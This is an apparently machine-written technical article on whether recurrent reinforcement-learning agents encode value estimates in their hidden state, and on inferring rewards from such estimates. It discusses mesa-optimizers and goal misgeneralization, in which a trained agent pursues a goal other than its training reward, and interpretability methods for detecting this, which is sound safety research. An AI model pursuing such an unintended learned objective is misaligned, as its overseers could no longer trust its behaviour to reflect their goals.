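# Value functions encoded in the hidden state of recurrent agents

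## Value functions, recurrent policies and learned goals

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each action. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent so that it receives more reward. A value function gives the reward an agent can expect from a given situation onward. Many agents are neural networks with a memory, and that memory may contain an estimate of this value even if nobody designed it to. Researchers look for such estimates partly for safety reasons. A network can score well in training while pursuing something other than its reward, and an estimate read from the network might help show what it is pursuing.

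### Reward, return and value

The return is the sum of the rewards from now on. Most algorithms discount later rewards, multiplying a reward one step later by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, a reward two steps later by γ², and so on.

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 1, all rewards count equally. A smaller γ gives earlier rewards more weight, and any γ below 1 keeps the discounted sum finite in a task that never ends, if the rewards are bounded.

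An agent's policy assigns a probability to each available action in every state of the environment. The state value V(s) is the average return from state s when the agent follows its policy. The action value Q(s,a) is the average return when the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards.

State values and Q-values both depend on the policy as well as the state. Suppose the step that reaches the exit of a corridor earns a reward of 1, every other step earns nothing, and γ is 0.9. If an agent always walks forward, the value three steps from the exit is 0.9², or 0.81. If it randomly stands still half the time, the value of the same spot is about 0.61, because the reward tends to come later. The first agent's Q-values at that spot are 0.81 for walking on and 0.73 for waiting one step first, so anyone who can read them knows which action is better before the agent moves.

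Values at neighbouring states constrain each other, and the Bellman equation states how:

V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)]

Here s is the current state, r the reward for the next step, s′ the next state, γ the discount factor, and E an average over the policy's possible actions and the environment's possible responses. In the corridor, 0.81 equals 0 + 0.9 × 0.9, where 0 is the reward for the next step, the first 0.9 is the discount factor, and the second is the value of the next square. Learning algorithms rely heavily on this equation because it lets them correct an estimate after a single step, without waiting for the episode (one run of the task from start to finish) to end.

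### Policies with a memory

At each step, a recurrent policy combines the current observation with the hidden state from the previous step to compute a new hidden state, then derives its action from that new state. The hidden state is a list of activations, which are the numbers that the network's units output. Training determines what these numbers encode; engineers don't assign them meanings.

Memory helps when an agent sees only part of its surroundings. For example, a T-shaped maze might have an arrow at the entrance that points towards the reward, which is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The junction looks the same in both cases, so an agent that uses only its current observation can do no better than estimate the value of turning left as half the reward. An agent that remembers the arrow can estimate that value as either the full reward or zero, and turn the right way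 every time. *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (2015) states more generally that a Q-value estimated from one observation can be arbitrarily far from the Q-value of the true state, and reports experiments in which adding recurrence narrowed that gap.

The maze also shows that the value of a situation can depend on what the estimator knows. If fog hides the arrow, the agent's best estimate at the junction is one half, while an observer who knows where the reward is would estimate one or zero. A researcher who compares an agent's internal estimate with the true value has to decide how much information to use when calculating it.

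If a policy has a separate entry for every possible history of observations and actions, the number of entries grows exponentially with time, as *Recurrent Natural Policy Gradient for POMDPs* (2024) points out. With ten possible observations and four actions, five steps already allow about a hundred million histories. A recurrent network instead compresses the history into its hidden state, which *Attention-Based Recurrence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Stochastic Partial Observability* (2023) describes as a learned, compact representation of past observations and actions. The most common design is the LSTM (long short-term memory), which uses gates to control how much of the old memory survives each step. It is still in use. *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (2025), for example, evaluates an LSTM agent that probes computer networks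 for weaknesses while seeing only fragments of the system it is attacking.

A recurrent agent can use its memory to fill in surroundings it cannot see, and also to carry an unfinished computation from one step to the next. The second use is possible even in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, which *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out is fully observable. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) largely reverse-engineers a recurrent agent that plays this game.

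### Actor and critic

Actor-critic methods train an actor, which outputs action probabilities, together with a critic, which outputs a single number estimating the value of the current situation. Researchers often call the critic itself "the value function". *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) explains that this is because the critic's purpose is to model that function.

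In the simplest version, the algorithm computes after every step the difference

δ = r + γV̂(s′) − V̂(s)

where V̂ is the critic's estimate. Suppose that in the corridor a half-trained critic puts out 0.50 for the square three steps from the exit and 0.90 for the next one. The agent steps forward and receives no reward. Then δ is 0.9 × 0.90 − 0.50, or +0.31: the step turned out better than the critic predicted. The algorithm raises the critic's estimate for the first square and makes the actor more likely to step forward there. A negative δ has the opposite effects.

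After training, an actor-critic agent selects actions using only the actor, so deleting the critic's output would not change its behavior. An agent trained by Q-learning, by contrast, normally takes the action with the highest estimated Q-value, so its value estimates directly determine its choices. In an actor-critic agent, value estimates can affect actions only through the network's internal activations.

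The designer chooses how much the actor and critic share. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, by Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), they share a recurrent core, which produces the hidden state, and a small layer that processes the core's output. The actor and critic are two "heads" on top of that layer. *Memory-based control with recurrent neural networks* (2015) keeps the two networks entirely separate and cautions that, if they share parts, an update to one may damage the other.

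Whether the actor and critic share a network affects how to interpret finding value in the hidden state. In a shared network, training on the critic's errors pushes the hidden state to carry whatever the critic needs to predict return. Finding value there would not be very surprising, though it may not be easy to decode. An actor with its own network has no such direct training signal, so if its hidden state contained value, the explanation would have to lie in the task of choosing actions.

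### Four quantities that go by the name of value

Much confusion in this area comes from using one word for four things.

| Quantity | What it is | How a researcher obtains it |
|---|---|---|
| True value | The average return that the agent in fact collects, counted in the training reward and under its own policy | Run the agent many times from the same situation and average |
| Critic's output | The number that the critic's head puts out | Read it off |
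| Decoded value | The estimate that a probe, a small and usually linear model, recovers from the hidden state | Fit the probe on recorded activations, then test it on new ones |
| Value that drives choice | The internal estimate, if any, that makes the actor prefer one action to another | Change the activations and see whether the actions change as predicted |

The critic's output can differ from the true value because the critic is an approximation. It can also become outdated. If someone moves the corridor's exit after training, the true values change immediately, but a critic that does not detect the move will keep outputting its old estimates.

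A different risk with decoding value is that the researcher fits the probe to predict value, and the probe will use anything in the activations that helps. In the corridor, the steady walker's value depends only on the number of steps to the exit, so a probe could predict value very well from a network that represents only distance.

Taufeeque and colleagues stress that decoding information with a probe does not show that the network relies on it, and that testing this requires intervening on the activations and observing the agent's behaviour. Their own results, which concern planned moves and not values, support this. A probe for the agent's upcoming directions reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 100) of about 72, but editing the hidden state along that probe changed the action accordingly in only 7% of cases.

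The quantity in the last row of the table may also not exist, because an actor can map situations to good moves through learned habit, without comparing any estimates. If it does compare estimates, only their order matters for picking the best action, so doubling every Q-value or adding five to each doesn't change the choice. Internal estimates can therefore be on the wrong scale and still guide the agent well.

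### Training reward and learned objective

The training reward determines which networks the learning algorithm favours, but the finished network need not pursue that reward. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard terms for this possibility. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A learning algorithm is an optimizer in this sense, since it searches through network weights. If the network it produces also runs such a search, that network is a mesa-optimizer (*mesa* is meant as the opposite of *meta*), and its objective is the mesa-objective. The base objective is the criterion used in training, which in reinforcement learning is generally the expected return.

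Hubinger and colleagues summarise the relation in two lines, on the assumption that the mesa-optimizer finds the best policy for its own objective:

θ* = argmax over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)]

π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

The learning algorithm searches for the weights θ whose policy π_θ scores highest on the base objective. The network with those weights follows the policy that scores highest on its internal objective, the mesa-objective O_mesa. The learning algorithm's search does not use O_mesa. It selects weights by the policy's actions, so all internal objectives that yield equally good actions on the training tasks score equally well.

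"Risks from Learned Optimization" describes an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. Throughout training, "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a maze with a blue door and a red object that is not a door, the agent may go to either. If it navigates skilfully to the red object, it has kept its competence but is pursuing a goal its designers did not intend. This outcome is now called goal misgeneralization, and later experiments have produced it in trained agents.

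More varied mazes would fix that problem, but a second example in the same paper is harder to fix. Pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the reward depends only on the lamp. An agent whose goal is lamplight and an agent whose goal is button presses will both press the button as often as they can. The delay before the reward shows that the reward depends on the lamp, so the training data distinguish the two goals, but the algorithm selects on actions, and both goals produce the same actions.

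Whether an agent has learned a goal is a separate question from whether it searches. "Learned objective" is a loose term for whatever a trained agent actually pursues, by search or by habit. Hubinger and colleagues stress that whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, not its behaviour. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle without optimizing anything. Their argument is theoretical, and they concede that the lack of a precise definition of "optimizer" makes it hard to judge a given network. They expect recurrence to favour mesa-optimizers, because a network that can store intermediate results has more time to compute.

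An internal value estimate could provide evidence about an agent's goal when its behaviour does not. If the button in the lamp example locked ten seconds before the episode ended, neither agent could do anything in those last seconds, and an observer could not tell them apart. But the lamplight still to come would be above zero until the last lamp came on, while the number of presses still to come would be exactly zero. A value estimate that had guided each agent's earlier choices would therefore differ between the two during those seconds. Researchers can also query a network about situations in which it never has to act. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* does something similar with a critic trained in the game environment Crafter, changing one feature of a state while keeping the rest fixed and recording how the critic's prediction changes. For the maze agent, the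 equivalent test would swap the colour of the door.

However, a network can contain an accurate estimate of the training reward without pursuing that reward. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish internalising the base objective, which makes it the network's own goal, from modelling it as a fact about the world. The button-presser could have a critic too, and it would learn to predict lamplight because the algorithm trains it on lamplight. If the actor and critic shared a network, that prediction would be in the memory the actor reads. A probe would find it there in both agents. Only an intervention that changed the estimate and left the rest of the memory alone could show whether the pressing depends on it.

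## Theoretical reasons for value to appear in a policy's hidden state

If a policy's hidden state contains a value estimate, the most obvious explanation is that the policy was trained with a critic that takes the same hidden state as input.

### A memory shared with the critic

When actor and critic share a recurrent core, the learning algorithm reduces a single sum of two losses:

L = L_actor + c · L_critic

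L_critic is the squared error between the critic's output and an estimate of the return, and c is a coefficient that the designer sets. The core's weights affect both terms, so every update changes them partly to make the critic more accurate.

If the critic's head is linear, its value estimate is V̂ = w·h + b, where h is the hidden state and w is a vector of weights. If the critic is also accurate, a linear probe on h can predict value, because the critic's head is already one. If there are more layers between h and the output, as in the Sokoban agent of Taufeeque and colleagues, h must still contain the information, but a linear probe may not be able to extract it.

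The actor may not use the value estimate even if the hidden state encodes it. Suppose the actor's head is also linear, with action scores Uh. Shifting h along w changes the critic's output and changes the action scores in proportion to Uw. If Uw is zero, the shift has no effect on the actor's choice at that step, however large it is. In a recurrent network, the shift also carries into the next hidden state and may alter later actions. The actor ignores the estimate only if the shift affects neither the current action scores nor later actions, and a probe can succeed whether or not this is the case.

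The designer's choice of c, a training setting unrelated to the agent's goals, also affects how well a probe can decode value from a shared memory. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, points out that the actor and critic need related but different features. If the critic's loss dominates, the shared features may predict return well but serve the policy badly. If the actor's loss dominates, the critic may become inaccurate.

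Giving the actor a separate network from the critic does not necessarily remove information about value from the actor, so such an actor may not be a clean control. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) compared shared and separate networks in agents without recurrent memory, trained on a suite of procedurally generated games called Procgen. It measured the mutual information between a network's features and the return the agent went on to collect, which is how much knowing one reveals about the other. Compared with sharing a network, separation raised this figure by 41% in the critic, as expected, but also by 37% in the actor. Perhaps the features that help an agent pick actions, such as an obstacle close ahead, also predict how well things will go.

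Some methods deliberately train the actor to encode value even when the critic has its own network. Phasic Policy Gradient, one of the algorithms that Garcin and colleagues studied, adds a value head to the actor's network and trains it periodically, while penalizing changes to the policy. A researcher who finds value in an actor's hidden state therefore needs to check the training procedure as well as the architecture.

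### What a policy needs in order to choose

Without any such training signal, the only pressure on the actor is to choose good actions, and for that it needs a ranking. A policy that turns Q-values into probabilities with the softmax function shows how little else the choice requires:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/τ)

The temperature τ sets how strongly the policy favours the better actions. The denominator is the same for every action in a given state, so it cancels when we take logarithms and subtract:

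log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) = (Q(s,a) − Q(s,b))/τ

If two actions have values of 0.81 and 0.73 and the temperature is 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.8. The better action is then about 2.2 times as likely as the other, with probabilities of 69% and 31%. Values of 10.81 and 10.73 would give the same probabilities, so the probabilities determine the difference between the action values but not V(s).

The softmax form is exact for an agent that maximises reward plus a bonus, weighted by τ, for the unpredictability (entropy) of its own actions. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, asked which rewards could have led such an agent to a given policy. They proved that one can pick any function v of the state, and the reward

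r(s,a) = τ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

will make π the optimal policy and v its value function (which here includes the entropy bonus). Counting unknowns shows why. With n states and k actions, a reward function consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1), because the probabilities in each state sum to one. That leaves n numbers free, one value for each state. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the same family of rewards in a more general mathematical setting.

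If v is zero everywhere, the reward becomes τ log π(a|s), an immediate preference for some actions over others, and the value function is flat. Every policy of this kind, even one that looks far-sighted, is therefore also optimal for an agent that gains nothing by looking ahead. So behaviour in one fixed environment is not by itself a reason to expect the network to encode V(s).

The result has less force if we know the reward. Suppose two actions earn the same immediate reward and lead with certainty to the states s′_a and s′_b. Then

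Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) = γ[V(s′_a) − V(s′_b)]

In the corridor from the previous section, stepping forward rather than waiting gains 0.9 × (0.90 − 0.81), or about 0.08. The policy's preferences thus reflect local differences in value. A researcher who knew the reward and the layout could add up these differences from state to state to recover V, apart from a constant, but the network can choose actions without computing that sum.

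Trained policies may contain less information about value than the softmax equation implies. As τ shrinks towards zero, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the best action. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that such a greedy policy reveals which action is best but not how much better it is than the others. Deep agents usually train with a small entropy bonus and stop short of the optimum, so the equation is at best an approximation for them.

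Garcin and colleagues give an example of how small an actor's representation can be. An agent inspects parts on an assembly line, accepts or rejects each one, and earns more for correct decisions. The smallest representation that allows perfect choices has two states, one for "accept" and one for "reject". It omits the number of parts still to come, even though that number affects the return. Ordinary training doesn't force a network to find the smallest representation, so this example doesn't contradict the 37% increase they measured.

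### Value when the agent cannot see everything

Memory matters when an agent has a partial view, because the agent has to work out what situation it is in before it can rank its options. If fog makes the agent in the T-shaped maze misread the arrow one time in five, the reward is on the left with probability 0.8 after one reading of "left". After a second, independent reading of "left", the probability is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94, so turning left at the junction is worth about 94% of the reward.

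These probabilities are the agent's belief state, or belief: a probability for each possible state of the environment, given everything the agent has observed and done. Bayes' rule updates it after every step:

b′(s′) ∝ O(o′|s′) · Σ_s T(s′|s,a) b(s)

The sum gives the probability of each next state s′, using the old belief b and the probability T that action a leads from s to s′. The factor O then weights each s′ by how likely it was to produce the new observation o′. The belief is a sufficient statistic, so two histories with the same belief have the same optimal Q-values. Computing something like the belief as an intermediate step would therefore help a network that has to predict Q from a long history.

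Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Belief states of POMDPs and internal states of recurrent RL agents*, tested whether recurrent networks learn to encode the belief in their hidden state. They trained recurrent Q-networks with five types of memory cell on two versions of a T-maze and two versions of a hill-climbing task in which the agent sees only a noisy reading of its altitude. At intervals during training, they estimated the mutual information between the hidden state and the correct belief.

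Information about the belief increased as the networks learned, and networks with more of this information tended to get higher returns. The linear correlation between the information and return was 0.82 in the plain T-maze, 0.55 in a version where the agent's moves were random 30% of the time, and about 0.60 in both hill-climbing tasks, though the rank correlation in the simpler hill-climbing task was only 0.30. Since return also increased with training, these correlations can't establish that more information about the belief caused the higher returns.

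The amounts are easy to interpret in the plain T-maze. Its corridor has 51 squares and the treasure can be in either arm, which makes 102 states. Identifying one of them takes 6.67 bits, and the best networks reached about 6.5. To act well, the agent needs to remember only one bit, the arm with the treasure, because it can see whether it is in the corridor or at the junction and can keep walking until it reaches the junction. The remaining 5.7 bits record how far along the corridor it is. They help predict the return, which is 4 at the junction and, with γ = 0.98, about 1.46 at the entrance, but they don't affect which action is best. The bit that decides the final turn makes no difference to V, since the best policy finds the treasure equally fast in either arm. The most likely reason the networks encode position is that they had to output Q-values.

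Lambrechts and colleagues also added variables that drifted at random and had no bearing on the task. During training, the hidden state's information about these variables fell while its information about the task variables rose, and both trends continued long after the policy had become optimal. The added variables affected neither the return nor the best action, so the experiment does not show which of these two kinds of irrelevance matters. The researchers left policy-gradient and actor-critic agents to future work but expected similar results, reasoning that a policy's value function approaches the optimal one as the policy improves. This argument suits a recurrent critic, but the T-maze gives some reason to doubt it for an actor with its own memory.

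A 2026 result shows that even a very simple memory can hold a belief. In a linear recurrent network, the new hidden state is the old one multiplied by a matrix, plus an encoding of the latest input. Bayes' rule is not linear, so it is puzzling that such networks do well in partially observable tasks. Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, start from the logarithm of the belief without its normalisation, w. For an environment that changes by itself, with transition matrix T, the exact update at step k is

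w_k = log(T exp(w_{k−1})) + log(likelihood of the new observation in each state)

If T only permutes the states, sending each to a different successor, the logarithm and the exponential cancel. The update becomes w_k = Tw_{k−1} plus the observation term, which a linear memory can compute exactly. Applying softmax to w then gives the belief.

The theorem extends this to any deterministic environment with finitely many states, provided that the agent's actions don't affect the transitions. If they do, the proof requires that each action takes different states to different next states, and the matrix has to change with the action. Moving around a ring meets this requirement, but moving along a corridor with a wall at the end doesn't, because the agent ends up on the first square both when it steps back from the second and when it bumps into the wall from the first.

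Zhao and colleagues construct a second filter, which gradually discounts old evidence, for transitions that follow a shuffle except for rare random jumps. When the probability of a jump is proportional to a small number ε, the filter's long-run error rate in identifying the state shrinks in proportion to ε log(1/ε), as fast as the best possible filter's. This result needs further assumptions, chiefly that every observation is possible in every state and that the probability of each observation differs between states.

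Zhao and colleagues tested the second filter in a small game with twelve positions on a ring, where the agent sees only which of four beacons seems strongest. With the filter built in, the agent quickly reached a high return. A standard linear memory trained from scratch needed 256 units instead of 12 to match a trainable version of the filter, and its return stayed below that of the built-in version. They made the built-in filter by hand from knowledge of the game, so the result concerns what a linear memory can represent and doesn't show that training finds the same solution.

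Computing value also takes more than a belief. For a fixed sequence of actions, the expected return is the sum over states of b(s) times the return from s, where b(s) is the probability the belief assigns to state s. A network that stores the log-belief would have to apply softmax and then take this weighted average, so a linear probe on its memory might miss the value even though the memory contains everything needed to compute it. If the environment is random enough, past observations carry no information about the current state, and the agent has no reason to store a belief.

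### The hidden state as a gradient of value

In the corridor, the choice between actions depended on differences in value between neighbouring states. For a robot whose position and speed vary continuously, the gradient of the value function replaces those differences. In *Neural Co-state Policies*, Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026) propose that a recurrent policy's hidden state should track this gradient. They base this on Pontryagin's minimum principle, a classical result in optimal control theory.

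Control theorists usually count costs instead of rewards, so here V*(x) is the lowest total cost still to come from state x. The co-state λ is the gradient of V*, which measures how much the future cost would change if the state shifted slightly:

λ(t) = ∇V*(x(t))

Let the state change at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the control (a motor force, for instance), and let cost build up at the rate q(x) + c(u). The minimum principle states that the best control at each moment minimises the Hamiltonian

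H = q(x) + c(u) + λᵀ(f(x) + g(x)u)

If the cost of control is quadratic, c(u) = uᵀRu, the solution is

u* = −½R⁻¹g(x)ᵀλ

Value enters this formula only through its gradient. For example, if an object at position x on a line has velocity u and cost x² + u², the optimal future cost V* is x², the co-state is 2x, and the best control is −x. At x = 3, V* is 9, the co-state is 6, and the control is −3. Adding 100 to V* at every state would change neither the co-state nor the control.

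The co-state evolves according to its own equation, and Leeftink and colleagues match the equation's terms with the parts of a recurrent network.

| Optimal control | Recurrent policy |
|---|---|
| Co-state λ | Hidden state h |
| Gradient of the state's cost, ∇q(x) | Input weights applied to the observation |
| Sensitivity of the dynamics to the state | Recurrent weights |
| Minimising the Hamiltonian | Linear layer that turns h into an action |

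The match is exact in the classical case of linear dynamics, quadratic cost and Gaussian noise. There, a memory h = Px̂ with a linear update holds an estimate of the co-state, where x̂ is the best estimate of the hidden physical state and P is a fixed matrix. Common recurrent cells pass their memory through squashing functions and gates that the co-state equation lacks, so for them the table describes only a resemblance. Leeftink and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch caused by squashing and leave LSTMs to future work.

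In the exact case, a linear probe cannot show whether the memory stores the co-state or the estimated state, because P is invertible and each is therefore a linear function of the other. On the line, for example, one controller might store x̂ and output −x̂, while another stores the co-state 2x̂ and outputs minus half of it. Their actions are identical, and a linear probe would find both quantities in both memories. It would miss the estimated value, x̂², in either.

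Leeftink and colleagues acknowledge that reward training also does not guarantee the alignment, so they add a co-state loss, which pushes the actor's hidden state to point in the same direction as the gradient of the critic's output with respect to the encoded observation. They tested it on eight simulated control tasks, with ten training runs per method and each observation blanked out with probability 0.5. With the GRU (gated recurrent unit), a common recurrent cell, the loss raised returns substantially on the four locomotion tasks. It slightly slowed early learning on the easier tasks and slightly worsened performance on a task that involves turning an object with a finger. A simpler recurrent network benefited little. When the researchers raised the blanking probability to 0.75, all the agents got worse. Those trained with the loss still did better than the others, but they were not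 inherently more robust to the extra blanking.

Leeftink and colleagues later ran experiments on two simulated humanoid robots, the Unitree H1 and the Berkeley humanoid. Their non-recurrent baseline, a network given the last eight observations, scored 99.1 on the H1 and 24.1 on the Berkeley robot. With only the current observation, it scored 77.9 on the H1. On the Berkeley robot, they also trained a GRU with co-state weights of 0 (reward alone), 0.02, 0.05 and 0.1. Every non-zero weight did better than 0, and 0.05 did best, though the 0.02 setting had only three runs and the 0.1 setting five.

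These gains come from networks trained to contain a value gradient, so finding one there doesn't show that it would arise without that training. The GRU trained on reward alone is more informative. On a task in which a simulated walker learns to stand, its returns improved, but its alignment loss stayed near 1 throughout training, which is the loss expected for two unrelated directions. Training on reward alone apparently did not produce the co-state.

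That conclusion needs some caution because the loss compares the two vectors coordinate by coordinate, so a network that stored the same gradient in a different arrangement of units would also score near 1. Leeftink and colleagues later replaced this measure with a linear probe, which doesn't require the two vectors to share coordinates.

### Where value should turn up

The arguments lead to different expectations for different networks.

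| Network | What its hidden state should contain | What it need not contain |
|---|---|---|
| Actor and critic share the memory | V(s), in a form that the critic's head can read | An estimate that the actor uses |
| Recurrent Q-network | Q-values, and the parts of the belief that affect them | Beliefs about variables irrelevant to the task |
| Separate actor, a few discrete actions | Enough to rank the actions | V(s), or the size of the gaps between actions |
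| Separate actor, smooth continuous control | Enough to compute the control, which may be an estimate of the state or of the value gradient | V(s) itself |

The T-maze would distinguish the first row from the third. If the training-signal explanation is right, distance to the junction should be easy to decode from a memory shared with a critic, but the signal for it may be weak or missing in an actor trained with its own memory. Both memories should encode which arm holds the treasure.

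A separate actor does have reason to represent the level of value in one kind of task, where it can stop and take a reward. Suppose the agent in the corridor can end the episode at any time for a reward of 0.5. With γ = 0.9, walking on is worth more than that from seven steps away (0.53) and less from eight (0.48), so the best action depends on the expected return. If the reward for stopping is fixed, the agent could just learn to walk on whenever the exit is within seven steps. But if that reward changes from episode to episode, no single distance threshold works. The actor then needs an internal quantity that rises and falls with the expected return and that it can compare with the reward for stopping, whether or not a critic ever trained it.

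## What a mismatch can and cannot say about goals

Suppose a researcher finds a quantity in an agent's hidden state that rises and falls with the expected return but differs systematically from the true value under the training reward. The difference might mean the agent is pursuing something other than that reward. To find out what, the researcher has to infer a reward from the encoded value.

### From value back to reward

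The Bellman equation builds values out of rewards, so rearranging it turns values back into rewards:

R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s′)]

The term γE[V(s′)] is the part of Q(s,a) that comes after the next reward, so subtracting it leaves R(s,a), the average reward for a single step.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that, in a known environment, the Q-function determines the average reward for every action in every state. It leaves open only how the reward varies with chance. For example, an action that gives a reward of 10 when a fair coin lands heads and 0 when it lands tails has the same Q-value as one that always gives 5, if the coin has no other effect.

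The calculation needs three inputs, and a researcher may be wrong about any of them: the encoded value, the discount factor behind the network's estimate, and the set of next states that E averages over. The discount factor may differ from the one used in training. If the network's estimate reflects mistaken expectations about what an action will do, averaging over what really happens gives the wrong reward.

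### Two routes to the exit

An agent stands at a fork in a maze. One path reaches the exit in 7 steps and the other in 13. Each step costs 0.1, arrival pays 11, and there is no discounting. The two routes are worth

11 − 7 × 0.1 = 10.3

11 − 13 × 0.1 = 9.7

After one step along the shorter path, six steps remain and the value is 10.4. The rearranged equation gives 10.3 − 10.4 = −0.1, which is the step cost.

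Now suppose that the network encodes a value of 11 for both routes. If arrival gives a reward of A and each step subtracts c, then A − 7c and A − 13c must both equal 11, so c = 0 and A = 11. These are the values of an agent that receives a reward of 11 for arriving and no penalty for the number of steps it takes. An agent that chose by these values alone would have no preference between the routes.

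The calculation is sensitive to small errors because the step cost is a small difference between two much larger numbers. The accurate network encodes 10.3 and 10.4. If the researcher assumes a discount factor of 0.99 instead of 1, the implied reward is 10.3 − 0.99 × 10.4, or 0.004, and the step cost almost disappears. With an assumed discount factor of 0.9, each step seems to earn a bonus of 0.94. A 1% error in either decoded value would also be about as large as the step cost.

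A preference for short routes doesn't show that the agent's objective includes a step penalty. If there is no penalty, γ is 0.9, and the reward comes one step after the last move, a 7-step route is worth 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, of the reward, and a 13-step route is worth 0.9¹³, or about 0.25. The agent prefers the shorter route because the reward comes sooner. An agent that doesn't discount, but expects every step to carry a 10% risk of ending the episode, would compute the same values.

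Varying the rewards can distinguish a step penalty from discounting. If the short route gives a reward of A and the long route gives B, an agent with the step penalty should take the long route when B exceeds A by more than 0.6. A discounting agent should do so only when B is more than about 1.88 times A. These thresholds are close when A = 1 (1.6 and 1.88) but far apart when A = 11 (11.6 and 20.7). This test can't distinguish the discounting agent from the one that expects interruptions, because they make the same choices whatever the rewards are.

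### Different rewards, same behaviour

Some differences between rewards don't affect what an agent should do. For example, multiplying all rewards by the same positive number only rescales the Q-values. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) studied methods that infer rewards from behaviour. If such a method assumes that the agent's choices are a softmax of its optimal Q-values, a wrong temperature is harmless because it only rescales the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate proved that this is the only error in the assumed model of behaviour that always preserves the reward's ranking of policies.

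A less obvious change is potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999 as a way to speed up learning. The designer assigns each state a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds to the reward for each step

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The optimal policies stay the same. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, sets out the proof, which consists of subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the Bellman equation. The result is the Bellman equation of the shaped task, with

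Q_shaped(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s)

Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, the actions keep their order.

Klassen illustrates why the bonus needs this form with a cyclist who loses 1 point per step and earns 100 at the goal. A bonus of 3 for every step toward the goal makes riding in circles score higher than reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm had this problem in 1998, when their simulated bicycle circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. With a potential-based bonus and no discounting, the rider loses by turning back whatever it gained by approaching the goal, so a full circle earns no net bonus.

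Shaping can make a goal impossible to identify from state values alone. If the potential Φ equals the optimal value function of the original task, the optimal state values of the shaped task are zero everywhere, although the best actions haven't changed.

In the two-route example, both routes start at the same fork, so shaping subtracts the same number from both Q-values and the gap of 0.6 remains. A network that encodes 11 for both routes therefore cannot be encoding a shaped version of the training reward. Comparing squares at different distances from the exit is less informative, because shaping can remove the difference between their values. If Φ(s) is −0.1 times the number of steps to the exit, a square 7 steps away has the shaped value 10.3 + 0.7 and a square 13 steps away has 9.7 + 1.3, so both come to 11. The agent still prefers short routes, because its shaped Q-values at the fork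 are 11 and 10.4. If a probe finds that state values don't fall with distance, a researcher should check the Q-values at a single fork before concluding that the step cost is missing.

Training a critic on the unshaped reward does not push it towards shaped values, but an actor with its own memory needs only the order of the actions. The initial Q-values can matter too. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but has Φ(s) added to its initial Q-values. For several learning algorithms, both learners make the same updates throughout training, and under a broad class of policies they behave indistinguishably. Their Q-values still differ by Φ(s) at every stage, so an offset that varies from state to state need not reflect a goal.

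Shaping is not the only change that preserves behaviour. Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse, that no other additive change preserves the optimal policies, but *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, points out that this proof relies on an assumption about the environment's transitions. In a single known environment, more rewards are compatible with the same optimal behaviour. In the maze, an optimal agent would still take the 7-step route if the other route were worth −100 instead of 9.7. Skalse and colleagues worked out how much each kind of evidence leaves open:

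| What the researcher knows exactly | What remains unknown about the reward |
|---|---|
| The Q-function | How it varies between chance outcomes of the same action |
| A softmax policy | The same, and any potential-based shaping |
| An optimal policy that uses all the best actions | Anything that leaves the best actions best and the others worse |

They also proved that anything computed from a Q-function contains at most as much information about the reward as the Q-function itself. This is a good reason to look for value inside an agent instead of only watching its actions, provided the network encodes true Q-values and not a shaped version of them.

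All of this assumes a single discount factor. If a reward shaped for γ₁ is used with γ₂, a term (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′) remains. It acts as a reward for entering certain states, and a large Φ can make it large. Skalse and Abate measured the distance between rewards on a scale from 0, for rewards that rank all policies identically, to 1. They proved that two rewards that explain the same behaviour under one discount factor can be a distance of 1 apart under another, even if the factors are almost equal. A similar result holds when the environment's transitions change slightly.

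These are worst cases, and a sensible method might never pick such an extreme reward. Reading values from the network also limits the error. If the researcher has the right values but the wrong discount factor, the implied reward is off by the error in the factor times E[V(s′)]. In the maze that was 0.01 × 10.4, which is enough to hide a step penalty but not the reward for arriving.

Watching an agent in several environments can also help identify its reward. Cao and colleagues proved that if two agents share a reward but have different discount factors, or face sufficiently different transitions, their policies together usually determine the reward up to a constant. With a single network, we could change the transitions by moving the walls of the maze. But the theorem assumes that each agent behaves optimally (with an entropy bonus) in its own environment, and a network trained in one kind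 of maze may get lost in another.

### Four combinations of value and behaviour

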